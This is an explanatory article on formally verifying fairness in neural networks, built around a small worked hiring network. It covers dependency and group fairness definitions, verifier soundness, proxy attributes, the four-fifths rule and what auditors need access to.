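# Formal verification of fairness properties in neural networks

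## What it means to prove a neural network fair

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a program behaves on every input it could receive. Fairness verification applies this to neural networks that make or inform decisions about people, such as whom to hire or who gets credit. A fairness verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a precise statement of fairness and tries to prove that the network satisfies the statement. If the statement is false, the verifier looks for a counterexample, meaning specific people whom the network treats in a way the statement forbids. Sometimes the verifier runs out of time before it finds either a proof or a counterexample.

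Interest in fairness proofs grew out of real cases of bias. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) cites racial bias in COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and gender bias in a recruiting model at Amazon. A proof could in principle settle whether a system is biased before it is used to make decisions about people.

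Fairness has several competing formal definitions. The simplest to check by hand is dependency fairness, which requires that two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex or race, always get the same decision.

### The network as a function

For the purposes of proof, a feed-forward neural network is a long formula. It takes a person's record as a list of numbers and passes them through one or more layers of hidden units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. In most fairness verification work, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay constant, so the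 same record always leads to the same decision.

ReLU suits verification because it consists of two straight pieces. A unit is either active, and passes its sum on, or inactive, and outputs zero. Once we know which units are active, the whole network reduces to a weighted sum of the inputs, which is easy to reason about. However, as Biswas and Rajan (2022) point out in *Fairify*, n hidden units split the problem into as many as 2ⁿ cases, one for each combination of active and inactive units. For 100 units, that is about 10³⁰ cases.

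Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, use a hiring network with only two hidden units as their example. It has three inputs: the applicant's interview score x₁, from 1 to 5; sex x₂, with 0 for female and 1 for male; and years of experience x₃, from 0 to 5. The protected attribute is x₂. The network computes

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.2x₃)

h₂ = ReLU(−0.2x₁ + 0.7x₂ + 0.4x₃)

score = 0.2h₁ − h₂

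and the applicant gets the job if the score is above 0.

A woman with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience has h₁ = 2 + 3.6 = 5.6 and h₂ = −0.2 + 1.2 = 1.0. Her final score is 1.12 − 1.0 = 0.12, so she gets the job. A man with the same interview score and experience has h₁ = 6.1 and h₂ = 1.7. His final score is 1.22 − 1.7 = −0.48, so he does not get the job. These two records form a counterexample pair, which is a pair of concrete inputs that together violate the property.

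The input domain, the set of all records under consideration, contains 5 × 2 × 6 = 60 records. These form 30 pairs of a woman and a man who are otherwise identical, few enough to list below. Each cell gives the woman's score and then the man's, and a dagger marks the pairs that receive different decisions.

| Interview score | 0 years | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
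| 1 | 0.40 / 0.00 † | 0.44 / −0.16 † | 0.28 / −0.32 † | 0.12 / −0.48 † | −0.04 / −0.64 | −0.20 / −0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 / 0.60 | 1.04 / 0.44 | 0.88 / 0.28 | 0.72 / 0.12 | 0.56 / −0.04 † | 0.40 / −0.20 † |
| 3 | 1.20 / 1.20 | 1.44 / 1.04 | 1.48 / 0.88 | 1.32 / 0.72 | 1.16 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.60 / 1.70 | 1.84 / 1.64 | 2.08 / 1.48 | 1.92 / 1.32 | 1.76 / 1.16 | 1.60 / 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.00 / 2.10 | 2.24 / 2.24 | 2.48 / 2.08 | 2.52 / 1.92 | 2.36 / 1.76 | 2.20 / 1.60 |

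The network treats 24 of the 30 pairs equally. In the other six, it hires the woman and rejects the man. Overall, it hires 28 of the 30 women and 22 of the 30 men. This happens because being male adds 0.1 to the score through h₁ but can subtract as much as 0.7 through h₂. In most pairs the man scores lower, by up to 0.6, but the decision changes only when the woman's score exceeds the threshold by no more than the gap between the two scores. One of the six pairs is borderline, because a man with an interview score of 1 and no experience scores exactly 0, and the network hires only applicants who score above 0.

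Dependency fairness concerns only the effect of the protected attribute, so a network can satisfy it while making poor decisions about everybody. In the two pairs in the top right corner, the network rejects both members of each pair for the odd reason that they have too much experience for their interview score. These pairs still count as fairly treated because both members get the same decision.

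### Why listing every record fails

The table is already a proof, because it covers every record in the domain. But checking every record soon becomes impractical for networks that people actually train. The German credit dataset, a standard test case in fairness research, describes 1,000 people by 20 attributes. For one network trained on it, Kim and colleagues put the number of possible records at over 435 trillion. A computer that checked a million records per second would need nearly fourteen years. At a billion per second, it would need about five days, but this network has only nine hidden units, and each additional attribute multiplies the number of records.

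Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) measured this growth in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, on a benchmark they built from US census data. The number of possible records rose from 38,000 with four attributes to 2.4 billion with eight. Listing every record was faster than their verifier with up to three attributes, and slower with more. If an attribute can take any real value, such as an exact income, there are infinitely many possible records and the method cannot be used.

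### Testing, estimation and proof

One response is to check only some of the records. Fairness testing tools generate pairs that differ in a protected attribute, run both members through the network and compare the decisions. Some tools pick the pairs at random, while others look for likely violations using the network's gradients, which measure how the score responds to small changes in the input. A violation found this way is conclusive, because anyone can rerun the two records, but finding none is much weaker evidence. Someone who tried ten of the 30 hiring pairs at random would miss all six violations about one time in fifteen, and if only one pair were a violation, they would miss it two times in three. Huang and colleagues make the same point about large domains, where even many tests that find no violation often cannot establish that a model is fair. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026)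 argue in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* that repairs based on sampled pairs can likewise leave unfair decisions among the people whom the sample missed.

Statistical estimation quantifies the uncertainty of sampling by attaching a confidence level to the result. If 3,000 pairs drawn at random show no violation, an auditor can state with 95% confidence that violations make up less than one pair in a thousand. This guarantee is enough for some purposes, but in a domain the size of the German credit one, the model could still treat hundreds of billions of records wrongly. The guarantee also depends on how the auditor drew the sample, which may include hardly any applicants of a rare kind.

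Verification aims at a statement with no such remainder, and it gets there by reasoning about whole sets of records at once. The hiring network shows how this can work without a list. The sum inside h₁ is never below 2, so that unit is always active. If h₂ is inactive, the score is simply 0.2h₁, which is positive. If h₂ is active, the formulas combine into

score = 0.6x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.16x₃.

Now suppose the interview score is at least 3. The lowest possible value of this expression is 1.8 − 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.4, at x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 5. Every applicant with an interview score of 3 or more therefore gets the job, whatever their sex, which settles 18 of the 30 pairs in a few lines. The argument also holds for fractional values, such as an interview score of 3.7 and 2.5 years of experience, so it covers infinitely many records, more than any table could list.

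Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) describe the general form of the problem in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. For a network f, a property consists of a precondition P on the inputs and a postcondition Q on the outputs. The verifier must decide whether Q(f(x)) is true for every input x that satisfies P. A counterexample is an input x that satisfies P but for which f(x) violates Q.

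Dependency fairness does not quite fit this form, because it compares two runs of the same network. The precondition describes a pair of records that differ only in the protected attribute, and the postcondition requires the network to make the same decision for both. Most neural network verifiers were built to check local robustness, which means that small changes to one given input leave the decision unchanged. Fairness is not tied to a given input, so the verifier has to consider every record in the domain along with its counterpart, while still allowing different pairs to receive different decisions. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such properties relational and describes them as much less explored than local robustness.

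Proofs can also concern rates. If each of the 60 hiring records is equally likely, the network hires 93% of women and 73% of men, and both figures are exact. A verifier for group fairness proves such statements about much larger domains, given an input distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible record. Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, present VeriFair, a tool that samples from the distribution and accepts a small chance of a wrong answer. They concede that FairSquare, an earlier tool that never answers incorrectly, gives the stronger guarantee in theory, but they set VeriFair's permitted error so low that it had essentially no effect on the results. A careful estimate of a rate may therefore serve nearly as well as a proof. Sampling cannot similarly replace a proof that no unfairly treated pair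 exists, since one unsampled pair is enough to make that claim false.

### What a verifier's answer is worth

How far to trust a verifier depends on whether it is sound and whether it is complete. Boetius and colleagues define a verifier as sound if all its proofs are valid and all its counterexamples are genuine, and as complete if it produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. Neither property implies the other. A program that always answered "undecided" would be sound but useless. Enumerating a finite domain is both sound and complete, but it may take too long to be practical.

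Much of the literature uses "sound" more loosely, for methods whose proofs are reliable but whose reported violations may not be. These methods compute an outer bound on the network's possible outputs, which is wider than their true range. If everything within the bound satisfies the property, so does the network. Otherwise, the violation may involve outputs that the bound allows but the network cannot produce, which Fukuda and colleagues call a false alarm. A verifier can check for this with little computation by running the two suspect records through the real network and comparing the outputs. If they do not violate the property, the verifier should report that part of the domain as "undecided". A verifier that follows this rule is also sound in the strict sense.

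"Undecided" has a second meaning that can mislead a reader who compares tools. Kim and colleagues call a region of the domain fair if every pair in it gets equal decisions, unfair if every pair gets unequal ones, and undecided otherwise. This convention suits the question of how much of the domain is fair. The hiring network as a whole is undecided under it, even though six counterexample pairs are known and dependency fairness therefore fails. Biswas and Rajan instead record a violation as soon as they find one counterexample, which suits a yes-or-no verdict on the property, and report "unknown" only when time runs out.

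Completeness guarantees an answer in finite time, but that time can be very long. Biswas and Rajan gave a standard logic solver 30 hours per network to decide whether each of 25 networks was fair, and it settled one. Their own tool, Fairify, which simplifies the networks first, settled 19 of the 25 within 30 minutes each. Like Fairify, most practical verifiers leave some questions unanswered but remain sound, because a false certificate of fairness is worse than none.

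### How the field developed

The idea of proving fairness came from program verification. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and Drews (2016), in *Fairness as a Program Property*, proposed to prove a decision-making program fair the way engineers prove that a program never divides by zero. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Program Bias*, presented FairSquare, which proves statements about group hiring rates, but the neural networks in its benchmark had only one or two hidden units. Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019), in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, introduced Libra, a tool formally published in 2020 that proves dependency fairness region by region. Fairify followed in 2022, and in 2024 FairQuant handled a network with 10,000 hidden units, though only six input attributes. Boetius and colleagues applied similar techniques to group fairness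 in 2025. General-purpose verifiers improved over the same years, helped by an annual competition that began in 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on its seventh edition in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The field's standard query language long limited each query to one network, which made comparisons between two runs awkward to express. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) removes that restriction.

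Proving a network fair follows the same steps with any tool. Someone first chooses the fairness property and the population it covers, and the proof applies only to these. The verifier then needs the network's weights and structure, in a form that matches the system in use. It checks the property with methods that differ between individual and group fairness. Someone then acts on the result, for instance by running the verifier longer on undecided regions or by repairing the network where counterexamples turned up. If the network's owner withholds the weights, an auditor cannot follow these steps and has to rely on queries to the running system or on cryptographic proofs that the owner supplies.

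## Choosing the fairness property and the population it covers

Verifying fairness requires stating it as a formula, and a network can satisfy one commonly used formula while violating another. Individual fairness properties compare two people at a time and must hold for every pair in the input domain. Group fairness properties compare how often groups receive the favourable decision, so they also depend on an input distribution.

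### Comparing pairs of people

Write a record as (a, z), where a is the protected attribute and z is everything else, and write D(a, z) for the network's decision. Dependency fairness is the condition

D(a, z) = D(a′, z) for all a, a′ and z in the input domain.

Exact matches are a narrow basis for comparison, since few people would think that an extra month of experience makes two applicants incomparable. Ma and colleagues give a relaxed condition that lets the other attributes differ a little:

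D(a, z) = D(a′, z′) whenever a ≠ a′ and |zⱼ − z′ⱼ| ≤ εⱼ for every other attribute j.

If every tolerance εⱼ is zero, this property is the same as dependency fairness. Suppose that for the hiring network we allow a difference of one year in experience and none in the interview score. There are now 80 pairs of a woman and a man to compare, and in 16 of them the two applicants receive different decisions. In one of these pairs, both applicants have an interview score of 1, and the network hires the woman with three years of experience but rejects the man with four. The dependency fairness check missed this case because it compared the man only with a woman who also had four years of experience, and the network rejects her too.

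Over a whole domain, however, the relaxed condition prevents experience from affecting anyone's decision. A woman with no experience must get the same decision as a man with one year, who must get the same decision as a woman with two years, and so on. If the interview score may also vary by one point, only a network that hires everybody or nobody passes. Ma and colleagues avoid this by applying the condition only around particular people. A verifier can also report how much of the domain satisfies the condition.

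The trouble comes from the threshold, where a tiny change in the score reverses the decision. Similarity-based individual fairness avoids it by comparing scores. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (2022) uses the condition

|f(x′) − f(x″)| ≤ δ whenever d(x′, x″) ≤ ε,

where f is the network's score, d measures how different two people are, ε is the largest distance at which they count as similar, and δ is the largest acceptable gap between their scores. It is a variation on a condition that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, which limits the gap in treatment in proportion to the distance. To check it, a verifier looks for the largest score gap, δₘₐₓ, among all pairs within distance ε. The property holds if δₘₐₓ is no greater than δ.

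Everything now depends on d. One option is a weighted distance,

d(x′, x″) = (Σᵢ θᵢ |x′ᵢ − x″ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

in which the protected attribute has weight θ = 0, so that two people who differ only in sex are at distance zero. For the hiring network, take p = 1, a weight of 2 for the interview score and a weight of 1 for experience. With ε = 0, the only pairs to compare are those that differ in sex alone, and δₘₐₓ is 0.6. With ε = 1, experience may differ by a year, and δₘₐₓ rises to 0.76. An auditor who chose ε = 0 and δ = 0.6 would pass the network, even though it makes different decisions in six of those pairs. With δ = 0.5 the network would fail, partly because of pairs such as the woman and man with an interview score of 3 and two years of experience, who score 1.48 and 0.88 and both get the job.

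The Mahalanobis distance also takes account of how attributes vary together. Its formula is

d(x′, x″) = √((x′ − x″)ᵀ S (x′ − x″)),

where S is a matrix chosen so that the quantity under the root is never negative. Suppose S has 1 on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, and consider only interview score and experience. An applicant who is ahead of another by one point and one year is then at distance √3, or about 1.73. An applicant who is ahead by one point but behind by one year is at distance 1, because the two differences partly cancel. *Individual Fairness Guarantees* uses such matrices to capture attributes that are correlated with the protected one. A domain expert can supply the distance, or an algorithm can learn it from data. In both cases someone has decided which differences between people ought to matter, and the proof takes that decision for granted.

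### The withheld attribute

Boetius and colleagues object that a developer can satisfy dependency fairness trivially by withholding the protected attribute from the network. If sex is not an input, no two records differ only in sex, so there is nothing to check. Giving everyone the same value for the attribute has the same effect. In the hiring network, setting x₂ = 0 for every applicant removes all six violations because the network then scores men by the formula for women.

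Other attributes can still serve as proxies by carrying information about the protected attribute. Suppose 30% of the men who apply, but only 5% of the women, have an interview score of 1 and at least four years of experience. With x₂ fixed at 0, the network rejects exactly these applicants. It therefore hires 70% of the men and 95% of the women, even though dependency fairness holds throughout.

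*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied models from pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. A model whose only input is gameplay data satisfies dependency fairness for race by construction, and pymetrics also aims to remove bias from each model before use. Yet at 10.62% of the positions with enough data to test, the models recommended Black applicants at rates low enough to invite scrutiny under US guidelines. Proxies for race are a likely explanation, but the researchers do not yet know why the tools are biased (Stanford University, 2026).

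People who verify dependency fairness reply that many networks do receive the protected attribute, and for these a proof rules out its direct use anywhere in the domain. When the proof fails, a verifier such as the one in *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) returns two concrete records. The rejected member of the pair can object that changing the protected attribute alone would have changed the decision. A low hiring rate for a group doesn't identify such a person. *Individual Fairness Guarantees* adds that a model can satisfy a group property and still treat someone in a way that person considers unfair.

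An auditor can also weaken the objection by widening the comparison. If postcode is a suspected proxy for race, the auditor can treat postcode as a protected attribute too, or give it a low weight in a similarity distance. This helps only with proxies that someone has identified. The objection is therefore right about what dependency fairness leaves out, and it is strongest when developers know in advance that they must pass this test. Deleting the protected column to pass removes direct use of the attribute, which has some value, but may leave hiring rates as unequal as before.

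### Comparing groups

Demographic parity addresses those rates directly. Let r_w be the probability that the network hires a woman drawn from the input distribution, and r_m the probability for a man. The property has two forms:

|r_w − r_m| ≤ τ (difference)

r_disadvantaged / r_advantaged ≥ γ (ratio)

Boetius and colleagues describe γ = 0.8 as a common choice. When all 60 records are equally likely, the hiring network's rates differ by 0.20 and its parity ratio is 22/28 = 0.786, so the network narrowly fails the 0.8 threshold.

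That verdict depends on defining the "disadvantaged" group as the one with the lower hiring rate. Boetius and colleagues fix the advantaged group beforehand as the historically favoured one. If that group is men, the ratio becomes 28/22 = 1.27 and the network passes easily. US guidelines compare each group with the group that has the highest rate, and this comparison identifies the disadvantage to men. A specification has to define which groups are compared before anyone runs the verifier.

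When the favourable decision is rare, the difference between two groups' rates can be small even though their ratio is far from 1. Hiring rates of 2% and 1%, for example, differ by one percentage point but give a ratio of 0.5.

Equalised odds, which Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2016, takes account of who deserved the favourable decision. Let Y = 1 for applicants who would do the job well and Y = 0 for the others. The property requires

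P(hire | Y = y, woman) = P(hire | Y = y, man) for y = 1 and for y = 0.

Equalised odds requires that women and men who are equally qualified, or equally unqualified, have the same chance of getting the job. To verify this, someone has to supply a joint distribution of records and true outcomes, which the network's weights do not contain. Employers rarely have one, because they find out how people perform only after hiring them. Bommasani and colleagues had four million applications but no independent measure of applicant quality, so they could compare recommendation rates but not test equalised odds.

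Recorded outcomes can also measure the wrong thing. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe a US algorithm that selected patients for extra care based on their predicted healthcare costs. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. If a proof of equalised odds had used cost as the "true" outcome, its definition of fairness would have contained the same error.

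### Why the group definitions conflict

Demographic parity and equalised odds cannot both hold exactly when the groups differ in how many members are qualified, unless the network's decisions carry no information about who is qualified. Let p be the qualified share of a group, t the chance that the network hires a qualified applicant, and u the chance that it hires an unqualified one. The group's hiring rate is

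tp + u(1 − p) = u + (t − u)p.

Under equalised odds, a qualified applicant's chance of being hired is the same in both groups, and so is an unqualified applicant's. If the groups have different shares of qualified applicants, their overall hiring rates can be equal only when qualified and unqualified applicants have the same chance of being hired.

For example, if 60% of women and 40% of men are qualified, and t = 0.8 and u = 0.2 for both sexes, the network hires 56% of women and 44% of men. The parity ratio is 0.786, as in the hiring example, so the network fails a threshold of 0.8 even though it satisfies equalised odds exactly.

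Keeping t and u equal across the groups also conflicts with predictive parity, which requires the people hired from each group to be equally likely to be qualified. In the same example, the network hires 56 of every 100 women, of whom 48 (86%) are qualified, and 44 of every 100 men, of whom 32 (73%) are qualified. Some gap remains whenever t and u are equal across the groups, except in extreme cases such as a network that never hires an unqualified applicant. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores in 2016, and Alexandra Chouldechova published a result of this kind in 2017 for tools that predict reoffending.

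These theorems concern exact equality, and a network can sometimes satisfy both properties if some tolerance is allowed. If 50% of women and 45% of men were qualified, the same t and u would give hiring rates of 50% and 47%, and the network would satisfy equalised odds and comfortably pass the 0.8 threshold. When qualification rates are far apart, a developer has to choose which property to prove, however good the verifier is.

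### How the population decides the verdict

For an individual property, the population is the input domain, and the probabilities of the records don't matter. The hiring network violates dependency fairness on the full domain, but it is provably fair for an employer who only considers applicants with interview scores of 3 or more.

The verdict on a group property can change even when the domain stays the same. The table below assumes that women and men have the same distribution of interview scores and that all values of experience are equally likely.

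| Interview scores of applicants | Women hired | Men hired | Parity ratio | Threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% at each score | 93.3% | 73.3% | 0.786 | Fails |
| 18% at 1, 20% at 2, 62% higher | 94.0% | 75.3% | 0.801 | Passes |
| 5% at 1, 10% at 2, 85% higher | 98.3% | 91.7% | 0.93 | Passes |
| 40% at 1, 30% at 2, 30% higher | 86.7% | 50.0% | 0.58 | Fails |

The network is the same in every row, but moving two percent of the applicants from the lowest interview score to a score of 3 or more is enough to turn a failure into a pass. In the strongest applicant pool, where the ratio is 0.93, the network still rejects men about five times as often as women (8.3% against 1.7%). The ratio is close to 1 because the network rejects few applicants of either sex. Anyone seeking a favourable certificate has a strong incentive to describe the applicants as stronger than they are, so readers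 of the certificate need to see the assumed applicant distribution along with the ratio.

#### Impossible records

Khedr and Shoukry define the input domain as a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each attribute. Boxes are convenient for verifiers, but they contain combinations that no person could have, such as an age of 18 and 30 years of experience. Categories such as occupation add more impossible combinations, because a network usually receives a category as a row of zeros with a single 1, and a box that allows every value between 0 and 1 includes inputs with 0.5 for nurse and 0.5 for plumber.

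Impossible records don't undermine a successful proof, because it holds for every record in the box, including those of real people. But when a proof fails, the counterexample pair may not describe real people. The usual remedy is to add constraints to the precondition, such as requiring age minus experience to be at least 16.

Changing only the protected attribute can produce an impossible record. The Adult dataset, a common benchmark drawn from US census data, records both sex and a family role that can be "husband" or "wife". Switching only the sex of a husband produces a female husband, a combination that may not appear in the training data. An auditor can exclude such pairs, but that also drops married people from the comparison. Changing both entries together keeps them in, but requires a less literal reading of "differ only in sex".

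#### Fitting a distribution to data

For a group property, someone has to estimate the input distribution from data on past applicants. The simplest method estimates each attribute separately and treats the attributes as independent, which can cause large errors when they are correlated. For example, suppose interview scores and experience are each uniform, as in the first row of the table, but everyone with an interview score of 1 has at most three years of experience and everyone with a score of 2 has at least four. The network then hires all of the women and 60% of the men, a ratio of 0.60. If the pattern is reversed, it hires 80% of both, a ratio of 1.00. Assuming independence would give a ratio of 0.786 in both cases.

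A richer model can represent such correlations but needs more data, which may be scarce for the groups at issue. Only 40.2% of the applicants in the pymetrics records stated their race. Bommasani and colleagues left out any position where fewer than 30 applicants had done so, and they expect their results to understate the problem. A verifier can compute the parity ratio of a fitted distribution with certainty, but it cannot guarantee that the distribution resembles next year's applicants.

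### One job or many

The pymetrics study is also the clearest evidence on whether to assess each job separately or pool them. Bommasani and colleagues examined 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, made between December 2018 and December 2022. With all positions pooled, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio is 52.5/58.3 = 0.90, well above 0.8, and earlier research by pymetrics had also found nothing to prompt scrutiny.

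The results were different when measured for each position. The models had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.62% of positions and on Asian applicants in 5.32%. The affected positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended these groups at the rate of the most favoured group for each position, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward. These figures include a correction for the number of positions tested, since some would fail by chance. Without it, the share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants is 17.6%.

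Pooling hides such disparities because they can cancel out. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, a co-author of the study, explains that a model might select too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, and the average would look balanced. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for each of two jobs, and the model selects 80 women and 50 men for the first and 50 women and 80 men for the second. The pooled ratio is 1, but the ratio for each job is 0.625.

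Verification should therefore use the applicant distribution of one position at a time, even when several employers share a network, as with 42 of the pymetrics models. A shared network may pass with one employer's applicants and fail with another's.

Fairness properties of a single network cannot detect when several networks reject the same people, because each rejection may be unobjectionable on its own. Among people who applied to ten positions, the pymetrics models rejected 4% from all ten, more than independent decisions would produce.

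### Legal thresholds and standards

The 0.8 threshold comes from US employment guidelines, where it is known as the four-fifths rule. Under the version that Bommasani and colleagues applied, a selection procedure has adverse impact if a group's selection rate is less than 0.8 times that of the most selected group and the gap is statistically significant. For two groups with selection rates s₁ and s₂ and n₁ and n₂ applicants, significance requires the size of

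z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

to be at least 1.96, where p̂ is the selection rate of both groups combined. At the hiring network's rates of 93.3% and 73.3%, z is 2.08 with 30 applicants of each sex and 1.70 with 20 of each, so the smaller employer would escape a finding of adverse impact.

The significance condition is unnecessary in verification, because a verifier calculates rates from a distribution instead of estimating them from a sample. But the legal test concerns the people who actually applied, so an employer with a proven ratio of 0.85 under a modelled distribution can still fall below 0.8 with its real applicants. Adverse impact does not by itself make an employer's conduct illegal.

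The rule's official standing is weakening. It belongs to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. NT Lakis reports that in June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines' treatment of disparate impact conflicts with Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring rules, then removed references to the guidelines from its regulations, though this has limited practical effect on private employers. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, intends to rescind its own interpretive rules in the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. When National Law Review described the plan, the EEOC had not yet issued a final rule, but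 the official agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Rescission would end the EEOC's endorsement of the ratio but leave Title VII in place, and developers could still use 0.8 as a technical threshold.

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires independent bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group, but the law sets no minimum ratio. Bommasani and colleagues criticise the city's guidance because its worked example appears to merge data from different positions and employers, the same practice that hid the pymetrics disparities. They also cite research that found limited compliance because employers have discretion over whether the law applies to them.

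The European Union's AI Act classifies most hiring systems as high-risk but prescribes no parity ratio. Its requirements for these systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but Ragnedda and Ruiu reported that month that the EU had postponed them while standards and guidance were completed. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one such standard, prEN 18283, on managing bias in AI systems. A fairness proof designed around the draft does not create a legal presumption that a system meets the Act's requirements. Compliance with a standard creates that presumption, for the requirements that the standard covers, only once the European Commission has published a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal.

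## What a verifier must be given, and what breaks the link to the deployed system

Besides the property and the population, the verifier needs an exact description of the system. Its proof applies to the network described, so it holds for real applicants only if the employer runs the same network in the same way. The table lists what the description must contain. The last column shows how a mismatch can invalidate one of two results about the hiring network: the proof that everyone with an interview score of 3 or more gets the job, or the parity ratio of 0.786.

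| What the verifier needs | In the hiring network | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and biases | Eight weights, including 0.7 for sex in h₂, and no biases | Retraining raises 0.7 to 1.2. A man with an interview score of 3 and five years of experience now scores −0.1 and is rejected. |
| Architecture and activation functions | Two hidden units with ReLU | A version for phones caps each hidden unit at 6. With an interview score of 3 and four years of experience, a woman scores 0.2 and a man −0.5. |
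| Preprocessing | None | The employer recodes interview scores from 1–5 to 0–4. A man with a score of 3 and four years of experience enters as a 2, scores −0.04 and is rejected. |
| Feature encoding | Female 0, male 1 | A new form swaps the codes. The network now hires 28 of the 30 men and 22 of the 30 women. |
| Position of the protected attribute | Second input | The verifier varies the third input, so its answer concerns experience instead of sex. |
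| Decision threshold | Hire above 0 | The system hires at 0 or above, and the parity ratio becomes 23/28 = 0.821. |
| Number format | Exact decimals | The system uses 64-bit arithmetic, and the ratio again becomes 0.821. |
| Input distribution (group properties only) | All 60 records equally likely | Real applicants have lower interview scores than assumed, which can cut the ratio to 0.58, as shown earlier. |

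Several of these items are usually missing from the file that stores the network. In *The CAISAR Platform*, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that translates one specification for several verifiers, and note that systems commonly rescale inputs at run time, outside the network, but the field's standard specification format omits this rescaling. Cordeiro and colleagues call the resulting problem the embedding gap. To close it, they divide the proof into three steps. The first shows that the network satisfies a property of its numerical inputs and outputs. The second shows that this property, combined with the preprocessing and the interpretation of the output, guarantees the intended property for real records. The third extends the guarantee to the whole program. Neural network verifiers normally supply only the first step.

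In the hiring example, the proof covers only 0 to 5 years of experience, so the second step would have to deal with an applicant who has 12. If the preprocessing code caps experience at 5, the proof applies. If the code passes the 12 through, a woman with an interview score of 4 scores 0.48 and gets the job, while an otherwise identical man scores −0.12 and does not.

A replaced model version is easier to detect. The auditor can record a cryptographic hash of the weights file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the hash of the file in use. If the hashes differ, someone must run the verifier again, even if the developer retrained the network on the same data with the same code. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an experiment in which repeating one training run on different platforms changed the accuracy by 2.9%.

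A hash can't detect what people do with the network's output. In the earlier example of the employer who only accepts applicants with interview scores of 3 or more, the network's parity ratio is 1. If recruiters turn down a quarter of the men it recommends and none of the women, the ratio for actual job offers is 0.75. The proof is still correct, but it only covers the network's recommendations.

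### Why queries cannot replace the weights

Verifiers compute bounds by following a set of inputs through the network. Boetius and colleagues explain that bound propagation treats the network as a chain of simple functions and applies a known rule to each one. For example, if h₁ lies between 2 and 5, then 0.2h₁ lies between 0.4 and 1. This calculation requires the weight, 0.2. Exact solvers also need the weights, because they translate every hidden unit into constraints that contain them.

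A query gives the output for one record and places no limit on the outputs for others. To see how much this leaves open, add three hidden units to the hiring network and subtract

100 × [ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4.4) − 2ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4.5) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4.6)]

from the score. The expression in brackets is zero unless x₁ + x₂ lies between 4.4 and 4.6, so all 60 whole-number records keep their original scores. But a man with an interview score of 3.5 loses 10 points and is rejected, while an otherwise identical woman gets the job. An auditor who had queried all 60 records could not tell the two networks apart.

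An auditor who does not query every record in the domain can prove that a fairness property holds from queries only if they know a limit on how fast the score can change between neighbouring records. They normally calculate that limit from the weights or rely on the provider to state it.

### What each level of access allows

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish several kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access covers the weights, activations and gradients. "Outside-the-box" access includes source code, documentation, training data and details of deployment. A fairness verifier needs both white-box and outside-the-box access, because the weights do not reveal the preprocessing or the threshold.

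| Access | Conclusions about individual fairness | Conclusions about group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights, with preprocessing and threshold | A proof over the whole domain, a counterexample pair, or "undecided" | Proven limits on each group's rate, for a stated input distribution |
| Gradients or scores | Counterexample pairs, which gradients make easier to find, but no proof over a large domain | Estimated rates, at any threshold if scores are available |
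| Decisions only | Counterexample pairs, and a proof only if the auditor can query every record | Estimated rates with a confidence level |
| Disclosed data only | A violation, if the data happen to contain a matching pair | Rates among the people in the data, if the data are genuine and complete |
| Cryptographic proof | The exact statement proved, without sight of the weights | The same |

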